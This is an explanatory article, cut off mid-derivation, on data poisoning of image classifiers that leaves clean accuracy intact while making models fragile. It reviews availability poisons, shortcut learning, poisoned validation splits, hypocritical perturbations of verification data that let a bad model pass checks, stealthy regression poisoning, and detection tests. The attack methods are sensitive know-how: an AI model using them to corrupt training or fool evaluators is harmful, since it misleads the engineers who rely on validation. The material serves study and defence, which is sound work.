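# Data poisoning that leaves accuracy intact and makes models fragile to small perturbations

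## Poisoned training data, accuracy and robustness

A classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its resistance to small changes in those inputs are separate properties. The usual check on a trained model uses held-out examples, called the validation set, and measures only accuracy. It can therefore miss some forms of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Many poisons lower accuracy, which the check will detect, but others leave accuracy roughly unchanged and make the model fail when its inputs are slightly noisy or altered. In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) presented an attack of this kind that, to their knowledge, nobody had described before. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list based on its pixel values.

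### Training data, validation data and the gap

A classifier computes its answer from a picture and its weights, which are a large number of adjustable values. The loss on a labelled example is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label high confidence and large when it does not. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Engineers hold back some labelled examples as validation data, which they use during development to compare versions of the model or decide when to stop training, and others as test data, which they keep for a final estimate of accuracy. Security researchers use "test" more loosely for any input to a finished model, so an attack "at test time" is an attack on those inputs.

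The training–validation gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and on held-out data. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports a large gap for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network reached 98% accuracy on its training data (loss 0.05) and 80% on the validation data (loss 1.2). It had overfitted, meaning it had learned peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones.

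People usually watch the gap between training and validation accuracy to detect overfitting. A gap can also appear when the training pictures come from different conditions than the validation pictures, such as another camera or season, or when someone has tampered with the training data. He et al. argue that conventional poisons are less threatening than people believe because they produce this gap and so alert the defender. But a network can also have a large gap without being poisoned, as Carlini and Wagner's did, with a gap of 18 points.

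### Accurate models that break easily

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error accordingly. Let ε be the largest change allowed to an input at test time. The natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong as they stand. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface on which its answer flips. The robust error, the share of inputs on which an adversary with budget ε can obtain a wrong answer, is the sum:

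$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Accuracy on clean validation data estimates only the natural error, $R_{\text{nat}}$. Zhang and colleagues show how much natural and robust error can differ by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε and alternating the correct label from strip to strip. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

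The example is contrived, but trained models behave in a similar way. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. When they changed each pixel's value in the test images by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%. That is a big change, though people can still read the digits. In another experiment on handwritten digits, the error on clean validation data leveled off during training, but the error on adversarial versions of the same data did not. They used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

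Better accuracy does not reliably bring better robustness. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared two CIFAR-10 networks with test errors of 11.5% and 22.6%. The more accurate network was easier to fool, requiring an average change of 2.3% of the image's norm, compared with 3.0% for the other. On handwritten digits, however, the more accurate of two networks needed the larger change.

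### What a poisoner may want

The attacker's aim largely determines whether ordinary validation will expose the poison. An availability poison lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, call this a generalization attack and treat it mainly as a form of protection, in which owners alter their pictures before publishing them so that anyone who scrapes them gets a useless model.

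A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in one corner. The attacker must be able to add the trigger both to training pictures and to the finished model's inputs. Without the trigger, the model can behave normally. Targeted poisoning, a related attack, makes the model fail on a few chosen inputs and needs no trigger.

Poisons of the remaining kind lower robustness. The model answers clean inputs about as accurately as before, but smaller changes to an input than usual can cause an error. These poisons don't fit neatly into the standard classification. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on predictive models by whether they harm availability, integrity or privacy, and its diagram includes availability, targeted, backdoor and clean-label poisoning but not poisoning that lowers robustness. Such poisons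 could count as integrity attacks because an adversary benefits by altering inputs later, but He and colleagues report that random noise also causes errors in their poisoned models, so the harm can occur without anyone tampering with the inputs.

### Clean labels and the perturbation budget

In a dirty-label attack the poisoner changes the labels of training examples, while in a clean-label attack the poisoner alters only the pictures and leaves the labels correct. A person inspecting the data would then see, for example, a slightly altered picture of a cat labeled "cat". The change has to be hard to see, so researchers cap it with a perturbation budget ε, usually the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. They write this limit as $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where δ is the change to the whole picture, and it allows any number of pixels to change.

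Budgets are often written as fractions of 255 because digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 3/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 117 to 123, a change of up to about 1.2% of the full range. With ε = 8/255, it can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3.1%. Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call 8/255 standard practice on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, while He and colleagues claim that their attack needs only 3/255.

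The symbol ε is used for two limits that are easy to confuse. It can mean how much a poisoner may change each training image, or how much an adversary may change each test input to a finished model. A small value for one implies nothing about the other.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

The poisoner chooses the data first, and the victim then chooses the weights by training on that data. Fowl and colleagues write this for an availability poison as one optimisation problem inside another:

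$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

$x_i$ is a training picture with label $y_i$, $\delta_i$ is the poisoner's change to it within the budget, $f$ is the model, $\theta$ is its weights and $L$ is the loss. The expression on the right describes the victim's training, which looks for weights with low loss on the altered pictures. The expression on the left describes the poisoner's choice of the permitted alterations that lead to weights with the highest expected loss on clean inputs.

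The victim's half of the optimization problem stays much the same whatever the poisoner wants. A poisoner who wants a backdoor changes the outer goal to low loss on clean inputs and a chosen wrong answer on inputs that carry the trigger. One who wants fragility looks for weights that give low loss on clean inputs and high loss on inputs close to them.

For some simple models, the inner problem has an exact solution. For neural networks, nobody can solve the inner and outer problems together directly, because each improvement to δ would require tracing its effect through the entire training run. Poisoners use approximations instead. Fowl and colleagues train one network on clean data, freeze it, and craft the poison against it. Others alternate between adjusting the weights and adjusting the images. The poisoner usually does not know the victim's architecture or starting weights, so a poison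 made with one network has to work on another. The formula does not guarantee that it will, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### How researchers test for fragility

Random noise is the mildest test because the changes mostly cancel. The researcher adds random values to the pixels, to imitate poor light or a bad sensor, and counts the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the cancellation with a linear model that multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. If an adversary moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size produce an average shift of zero, and the typical shift in either direction is about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$ if the weights are of similar size. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the adversary's change shifts the output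 about 55 times as far as a typical random change.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, exploits this. It computes for each pixel value whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss, then moves all of them by ε in the harmful direction at once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the picture back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture from this that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better.

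DeepFool instead searches for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. It treats the classifier as linear near the current picture, which gives a simple formula for the distance to the nearest decision boundary. It then steps to that boundary and repeats the process until the label changes. Its inventors do not claim that it always finds the true minimum.

The Carlini–Wagner attack also looks for a small change $\delta$ to the input $x$. It minimises $\|\delta\| + c\,g(x+\delta)$, where $g$ is zero or negative exactly when the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, and the constant $c$ balances the two terms. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as generally more powerful than FGSM and requiring more computation.

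Whether a model appears robust can depend on the attack used to test it. Earlier attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner later broke on every image they tried. An attack may fail because it is weak, even if the model is fragile. A successful attack proves that the smallest change that can fool the model is no larger than the one the attack found.

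Relative robustness, ρ̂, condenses such a search into one figure for a model:

$$\hat{\rho}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\|\hat{r}(x)\|_p}{\|x\|_p}$$

For each picture $x$ in the held-out set $D$, $\hat{r}(x)$ is the smallest successful change that the attack found. The formula divides the size of that change by the size of the picture and averages the results. With $p=2$, size means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. This means that DeepFool had to change a picture by only 0.19% of its size, on average, to alter the network's answer.

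With FGSM the same network scored 0.047, about 25 times as much, only because FGSM was worse at finding small changes. He and colleagues further complicate comparison by using $p=2$ for DeepFool and $p=\infty$, the largest single pixel value, for FGSM and PGD. They also report ρ̂ as a percentage, so 0.28 in their results means 0.28% of the picture's size. A comparison of two models is sound only when the attack, the measure of size and the pictures are the same.

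### Adversarial training

The main defence against adversarial examples is to train on them. Mądry and colleagues define adversarial training as a minimisation over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

At each step of adversarial training, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD against the current weights to find changes within the allowed size that raise the loss, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy against a strong PGD attack, which was a good result at the time but is still far from safe.

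Adding random noise during training is no substitute for adversarial training. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a network without any defence misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Adversarial training with FGSM reduced the error rate to 17.9%, while training with two types of random noise of the same maximum size resulted in error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

Training on poisoned data can look like adversarial training, since some poisons are themselves adversarial examples. But Fowl and colleagues point out that a poisoned picture carries one fixed change, which the model only has to fit, while adversarial training recomputes the change as the weights move. An adversarially trained model therefore has to give the right answer throughout the region within ε of each training picture. If the training data are poisoned, each of those regions is centred on a picture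 that the poisoner has already altered.

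## What the gap between training and validation accuracy catches and misses

The gap between training and validation accuracy exposes an availability poison when the validation pictures are clean. The network scores close to 100% on its altered training pictures and no better than guessing on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10 the difference can exceed 80 points, compared with 18 for Carlini and Wagner's overfitted network. But the check fails if the validation pictures carry the same poison or someone alters them later, and it can't reveal harm to anything but accuracy.

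### Poisons that clean validation pictures expose

Fowl and colleagues change each training picture, within the budget ε for training pictures, to raise the loss of their frozen network, with weights $\theta^*$, on the correct label:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i)$$

The results are adversarial examples for the frozen network, but they keep their correct labels. In a class-targeted version, the poisoner picks one wrong class for each true class and lowers the loss on that wrong class instead, for example by moving every dog picture towards "cat".

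ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, reached 94.56% validation accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. After training on pictures poisoned with changes of maximum size ε = 8/255, it scored 99.99% on those pictures but 6.25% on clean validation pictures, below the 10% expected from guessing. It scored only 6.16% on the clean originals of its training pictures, so it also failed on pictures whose poisoned versions it had trained on. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered validation accuracy only to 90.52%.

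Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features that the poison adds. Changing a dog picture until the frozen network classifies it as a cat adds faint features that networks use to recognise cats. The victim's network is trained on these features with the label "dog", so it learns to associate them with dogs and later misclassifies clean cat pictures as dogs. The poisoned networks did confuse the same classes as the frozen one. When the researchers relabelled the poisoned pictures with the frozen network's wrong classifications, validation accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

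On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the untargeted poison lowered validation accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the class-targeted one lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the untargeted version pushes most pictures into a small number of classes, so its features barely predict a picture's label and the network does not use them.

Error-minimising noise lowers the loss instead. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed it as a protection for published pictures. The weights and the noise serve the same goal:

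$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i)$$

The procedure, as Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe it, alternates between training the weights for some steps and adjusting the noise to reduce the loss further. The idea is that training has nothing to correct when a picture's loss is already near zero. The noise can be different for each picture (sample-wise) or the same for all pictures of a class (class-wise). In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-18 reached 19.85% clean validation accuracy after training on pictures with this noise.

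### Why the network learns a shortcut

A network trained on error-minimised pictures learns the noise. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) defines a shortcut as a feature that correlates with the labels in the training data but does not carry over to test data. It reports that the changes several availability poisons make to pictures are almost linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values is nearly enough to tell which class a change belongs to. In its experiments, networks relied on such shortcuts even when the shortcuts were too faint to see and mixed with the pictures' normal features.

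Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) found in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* that the poisoned images can be linearly separable, as well as the added noise. A linear model fitted 99.99% of CIFAR-10 training images with error-minimising noise but only 46.53% of clean ones.

Their simplest poison shows how a change of 8/255 can outweigh the rest of a picture. For each class $j$ they draw a random pattern $v_j$ whose entries are all either +ε or −ε, and add it to every picture of that class. A linear rule then multiplies the picture by each pattern, value by value, sums the products and picks the class with the largest total. For a poisoned picture of class $y$, the total for the correct class is

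$$v_y\cdot(x+v_y)=v_y\cdot x+d\,\epsilon^2$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with $d=3072$ and ε = 8/255, the second term is about 3.0. The first term is the chance overlap between the picture and a random pattern. If the pixel values are all near 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is typically about 0.9 in either direction. The correct class therefore nearly always wins, and the rule labelled 49,963 of 50,000 poisoned training pictures correctly. A clean picture has no added pattern, so only the chance overlaps remain and the rule has little to go on.

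Zhu and colleagues also prove that such a dataset is linearly separable with a probability of at least

$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right)$$

for $N$ pictures and $C$ classes. With CIFAR-10's numbers and ε = 8/255 this bound is negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing there and the evidence is the experiment.

### How much of the data the poison must cover

The huge gaps appear when the poisoner alters all the training data. Existing availability poisons usually need full poisoning to work, according to *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), because the network can learn the real features from clean pictures. Fowl and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, then on the clean pictures alone. When 20% of the mixture was clean, validation accuracy was 88.23% with the mixture and 87.90% with the clean pictures alone. When 50% was clean, the figures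 were 92.20% and 92.48%.

The poisoned pictures were therefore almost worthless, but they didn't ruin the model. The gap also stops being a clear sign of poison, because a network that scores 88.23% on validation data can have a gap of at most about 12 points, less than Carlini and Wagner's network had without any poison.

Average accuracy can also hide severe damage to a small group. In a face-recognition experiment, Fowl and colleagues altered only the pictures of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. If those people made up 1% of the validation pictures, average accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. An engineer would have to check accuracy for each person to notice the damage.

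### Giving up damage for stealth

Attackers know that defenders watch accuracy. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which presents an attack on chosen inputs, states that poisoning must not lower accuracy too much if it is to stay undetected, and reports little drop. An attacker who wants to harm accuracy in general has a harder problem, because the drop in accuracy can reveal the attack.

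Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, study this trade-off for regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. Their attacker chooses both the inputs and the target values of the poisoned examples added to the training data. The attacker balances raising the model's mean squared error on clean data against lowering the risk that a defence will recognise the added examples as malicious. Aggressive examples each do more damage but tend to lie far from the clean data, and an attacker who uses stealthier ones needs more of them. The researchers consider it realistic for an attacker to add many examples when the training data come from many sensors of the same make, because a flaw that lets the attacker into one sensor gives access to the others with little extra effort.

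The attacker in this study knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacks still got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one. One defence, TRIM, repeatedly selects the training examples with the lowest loss and trains on those. Many such defences need to know in advance what fraction of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate can harm even a clean model. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose rejecting examples according to how uncertain the model's predictions are, which improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned examples.

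These results concern defences that filter training examples. They do not show that the damage would escape a clean validation set, since the attacker still aims to raise the error on clean data. But a moderate rise might go unnoticed if the engineer has no earlier model to compare with.

### Validation pictures from the poisoned pool

Engineers often receive one collection of labelled pictures and split it at random into training and validation data. If someone poisoned the collection before the split, both parts carry the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by testing each trained network on clean validation pictures and on poisoned ones:

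| Poison | Accuracy on clean validation pictures | Accuracy on poisoned validation pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| One random pattern per class | 10.46% | 100.0% |
| One pattern per class, constant within each of 16 regions | 15.27% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 10.02% | 99.99% |
| Neural tangent generalization attack | 10.10% | 99.98% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.63% | 99.98% |

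The neural tangent generalization attack computes its changes from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks, and autoregressive noise comes from a process that generates each value from earlier ones. Models trained on any of the five poisons are nearly useless on clean pictures, but a victim who validated on the poisoned pool would see almost no gap between training and validation accuracy and would conclude that training had gone unusually well.

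The reason this works is clear when every picture in a class has the same pattern, but less clear for sample-wise noise, which the poisoner computes separately for each picture. Zhu and colleagues found that sample-wise and class-wise changes resemble each other, and the 99.99% in the table confirms that the network had learned something that held-out pictures of the same class share. That result also counts against the idea that error-minimising noise works by leaving nothing to learn, because a network that had learned nothing would not recognise new poisoned pictures.

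The obvious remedy is to validate on pictures from a source the poisoner could not reach. Where no such pictures exist, Zhu and colleagues offer two tests of the training collection. One trains a linear model or a two-layer network on the collection and flags it if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The two-layer network fitted 57.33% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and at least 97.52% of the pictures in each of six poisoned versions. The linear model is less reliable. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it fitted 31.71% of clean pictures and only slightly more, 37.41%, of pictures with error-maximising noise, the kind of poison that Fowl and colleagues make.

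The other test shifts every pixel value in the training pictures by a large constant, such as −0.5, trains a network on them and measures its accuracy on unshifted held-out pictures. The shift destroys much of what a network can learn from ordinary pictures but leaves the shortcut usable. Accuracy was 49.08% for clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97.85% for the same six poisons. In a partial-poisoning experiment, the test flagged all five poisons tried when they covered 60% of the data, but only two at 40%.

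Zhu and colleagues report that the tests also flag hypocritical perturbations, a training poison meant to reduce robustness. But both tests detect features that are suspiciously easy to learn, so a poison without such features could pass. The 70% threshold also depends on the dataset. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model distinguished clean handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, so the test with a linear model would wrongly flag that dataset as poisoned.

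### Altered verification data

Comparing training and validation accuracy can fail to expose a bad model even when the training data and the original validation pictures are unaltered, if someone alters the pictures used to judge the finished model. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, call these pictures the verification data and describe an attacker who wants a bad model to pass. In one of their examples, the attacker poses as a road cleaner and makes faint changes to stop signs on the official test route for self-driving cars.

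The attacker uses hypocritical examples, which are adversarial examples in reverse. Take a picture $x$ that the model gets wrong, with correct label $y$. A hypocritical example is a picture $x'$ within ε of $x$ that the model gets right. To find one, Tao and colleagues run PGD downhill on the loss instead of uphill:

$$x_{\text{hyp}}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x',y)$$

ε limits how much the validation images can be perturbed, and is set to 8/255. The labels remain correct, so a person who checks them will find nothing wrong.

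They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, about 90% of which were therefore false. It scored 9.8% on clean verification pictures, as poorly as guessing, and 100% on the altered ones. The table gives results for three other kinds of network, with accuracy on clean pictures first and on altered pictures second:

| What the network trained on | Plain fully connected network | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 |
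|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (random weights) | 8.56% → 99.56% | 9.76% → 57.25% | 10.06% → 40.64% |
| Pictures with random labels | 9.92% → 100.00% | 9.94% → 99.86% | 10.21% → 100.00% |
| Poisoned pictures | 57.60% → 99.50% | 12.19% → 99.49% | 10.42% → 100.00% |
| Clean pictures and labels | 58.09% → 99.31% | 92.90% → 100.00% | 95.41% → 100.00% |

Good and bad trained networks in the table have nearly the same accuracy on the altered pictures. The alterations sometimes raise an untrained network's accuracy less, especially when there are many classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, they raised the accuracy of an untrained ResNet-18 only from 0.49% to 4.50%, but raised that of a ResNet-18 trained on random labels from 0.48% to 99.99%.

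These results come from the same fragility that makes adversarial examples possible. If a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one, a small change can often do the reverse. Adversarial training helps, but not enough. A ResNet-18 that Tao and colleagues trained with PGD on clean CIFAR-10 scored 84.08% on clean pictures and 96.92% on altered ones. They relate the two figures by

$$A_{\text{hyp}}=1-(1-s)(1-A_{\text{clean}})$$

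where $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{hyp}}$ are the accuracies on clean and altered pictures, and $s$ is the share of the model's errors that the attacker can hide. This gives $s\approx 81\%$. For the adversarially trained network on Tiny-ImageNet, which went from 47.23% to 71.95%, it is about 47%.

Tao and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises a network for changing its prediction on hypocritical versions of its training pictures. For a given loss of clean accuracy, hypocritical examples hid fewer errors in networks trained this way than in networks trained with TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, but Tao and colleagues still call the remaining risk non-negligible. Measuring accuracy under adversarial attack would not make the check reliable for ordinarily trained networks either, because the good and bad VGG-16 networks in the table all scored below 1%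 on adversarial examples with the same budget.

The attack is demanding because the attacker needs the finished model's weights to compute the changes. If the engineer fixes the verification pictures before training and nobody can alter them afterwards, the attacker would have to act before those weights exist. An attacker might compute the changes on another model and hope they also work on the real one, but Tao and colleagues leave open whether they would.

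Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker who can alter verification data could also hide an availability poison, because the model's poor performance would no longer reveal it.

### A low loss on the wrong problem

Clean accuracy does not reveal damage to an image classifier's robustness, even when it is measured on untouched validation data. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (McShannon and Dietrich, 2026) describes a comparable failure outside image recognition, in which the training loss is low but the answer is wrong.

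A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution of a differential equation, such as the velocity of a fluid at each point in a container. It needs no labelled examples. Training lowers a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\lambda)=\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_i\big|\mathcal{N}[\hat u;\lambda](x_i)\big|^2+\text{boundary and initial terms}$$

where $\hat u$ is the network's solution, $\lambda$ is a physical parameter such as viscosity, and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how far the solution is from satisfying the equation at the point $x_i$. Users commonly take a low loss as evidence that the solution is right. McShannon and Dietrich replaced $\lambda$ with $\lambda(1+\delta)$ before training, so the network learned to solve the wrong equation. This alters the loss function and not a dataset, and it could just as well happen through a configuration error.

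The clearest case is a square cavity of fluid with a moving lid. The changed parameter is the Reynolds number, which expresses how strongly the fluid's inertia outweighs its viscosity. With the intended value of 400, the loss averaged 0.0088 over three training runs. Doubling the value to 800 lowered the loss to 0.0071, so a user who compared only the losses would prefer this model, even though its solution differed from the correctly trained network's by 71%.

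The other results are less striking. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, tripling the viscosity changed the solution by only 8%. For an equation describing how a substance spreads in a moving fluid, tripling the diffusivity changed the solution by about 40%, but the loss also roughly quadrupled, from 0.000006 to 0.000025. An engineer with a correctly trained network for comparison might notice the higher loss, though both values look tiny.

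Randomness in training also complicates the cavity results at a Reynolds number of 100. In single runs, training at 90 instead changed the solution by 62.5%, while training at 50 changed it by only 13.4%. McShannon and Dietrich attribute the large error at 90 to networks fitting smoother flows more easily, but the flow at 50 should be smoother still. Three networks they trained with the same wrong parameter also differed more from one another than from the correct network. Part of the difference at this setting therefore probably comes from chance rather than the altered parameter.

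None of the six checks they tried worked reliably in all settings. For example, comparing the loss with that of a correctly trained network revealed the wrong parameter at a Reynolds number of 100, where the loss was 2.7 times as high, but not at 400. Checking whether the solution conserved fluid volume had the same weakness, since the altered networks did worse than the correct one at 100 but better at 400.

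Their own test, the loss sweep, keeps the trained network fixed and computes how well its solution satisfies the equation for a range of parameter values:

$$\hat\lambda=\arg\min_{\lambda}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}}(\hat u;\lambda)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}}$, the part of the loss that comes from the equation, should be lowest near the value used in training. Its minimum fell between 100 and 105 for three correctly trained cavity networks with a stated Reynolds number of 100, and between 145 and 155 for three networks secretly trained at 150. The sweep also recovered the exact training value in one test of each of the other two equations.

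The sweep doesn't require retraining or a reference solution, but the user has to know which parameter might be wrong and what range to search. McShannon and Dietrich suggest accepting a model if the lowest point is within 25% of the stated value. That rule separated their cavity networks perfectly, but a network trained at 90 instead of 100 would pass, even though that change produced the 62.5% difference.

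## How a model can have low loss and high curvature

The loss at a clean picture does not determine how fast the loss rises when the picture changes. Two models can have the same loss on every validation picture even though one gives a wrong answer after a change only a quarter as large as the other needs. The models differ in the slope of the loss around each picture and in its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes.

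### The loss around one input

For a small change δ to a picture $x$, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates the new loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx \ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The gradient $g$ holds the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and the input Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the same values. The gradient term grows in proportion to the size of the change and switches sign when the change is reversed. The Hessian term grows with the square of the size and keeps its sign. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest. For a change of Euclidean length $r$, the gradient term can add at most $r\|g\|$ to the loss and the Hessian term at most $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}r^2$.

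If each pixel value receives independent, zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ, the gradient term averages to zero, but the Hessian term averages $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. High curvature can therefore make a model sensitive to random noise as well as to deliberate attacks.

### Two models with the same loss

A logistic model for two classes is simple enough to calculate by hand. It computes a margin $m=w\cdot x+b$, which is positive when its answer is correct, and gives the correct class the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$. The loss is $-\log p$, and its derivatives are

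$$g=-(1-p)\,w,\qquad H=p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}$$

The only nonzero eigenvalue of $H$ is $p(1-p)\|w\|^2$. The model's answer changes where $m=0$, a distance $m/\|w\|$ from the picture. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the margin is 4.6, whatever the length of $w$, because the offset $b$ can be adjusted to keep the margin the same.

| | Weight norm 10 | Weight norm 40 |
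|---|---:|---:|
| Loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Top eigenvalue of the input Hessian | 0.99 | 15.8 |
| Distance to the decision boundary | 0.46 | 0.11 |

With a norm of 40 instead of 10, the curvature is 16 times as high and the boundary is a quarter as far away. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value would flip the answer about twice in a million draws with norm 10 and about once in eight with norm 40.

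Suppose the pictures of two classes differ by 0.92 in one feature and by 0.23 in a fainter one. Training could produce a model that relies on either one. A model that relies on the stronger feature reaches 99% confidence with a weight norm of 10, while a model that relies on the fainter feature needs a norm of 40. On validation pictures that contain both features, the two models have the same loss and perfect accuracy.

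### Where the approximation fails

The expansion is accurate only for small changes. If an attacker moves the picture straight to the decision boundary, the gradient term adds 0.046 to the loss and the Hessian term adds 0.105, so the expansion predicts a loss of about 0.16 for either model. The true loss there is 0.69, because the model gives each class a probability of one half. The factor $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.0099 to 0.25, so the curvature at the boundary is 25 times the curvature at the original picture.

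This matters for any estimate of robustness that uses curvature at clean pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used the expansion to estimate the length of the smallest change $r^*$ that raises the loss by the amount $c$ needed for an error:

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\lambda}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\lambda c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)\le\|r^*\|\le\frac{|g^{\top}u|}{\lambda}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\lambda c}{(g^{\top}u)^2}}-1\right)$$

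Here $\lambda$ is the top eigenvalue and $u$ is its unit eigenvector. If the gradient stays the same, both bounds shrink as the curvature grows. They coincide when the gradient lies along $u$, as it does in the logistic model, and then give distances of 1.08 for norm 10 and 0.27 for norm 40. These are more than twice the true distances, which also differ by a factor of four between the two models. The theorem is still correct, because it bounds the distance at which the quadratic approximation reaches the threshold, and the model itself reaches the threshold at a much shorter distance.

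A guarantee has to allow for the highest curvature anywhere along the path. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, proves such a bound for changes of any size to the features that enter a network's last layer. For the logistic model, whose features are the pixels themselves, it reads

$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\le\|g\|\,\|\delta\|+\frac{\|w\|^2}{8}\|\delta\|^2$$

This guarantees that the answer stays the same within a distance of 0.23 for norm 10 and 0.057 for norm 40, which are half the true distances. For a deep network, a guarantee about pixels also requires a limit on how fast the features can change as the image changes.

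### The input Hessian of a neural network

Many image classifiers are piecewise linear. Their hidden units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the class scores are linear in the picture, $z=Jx+b$, where row $k$ of the matrix $J$ is the gradient of class $k$'s score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss for the correct class $y$ is

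$$\ell=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating once with respect to the scores gives $p-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal. The chain rule then yields

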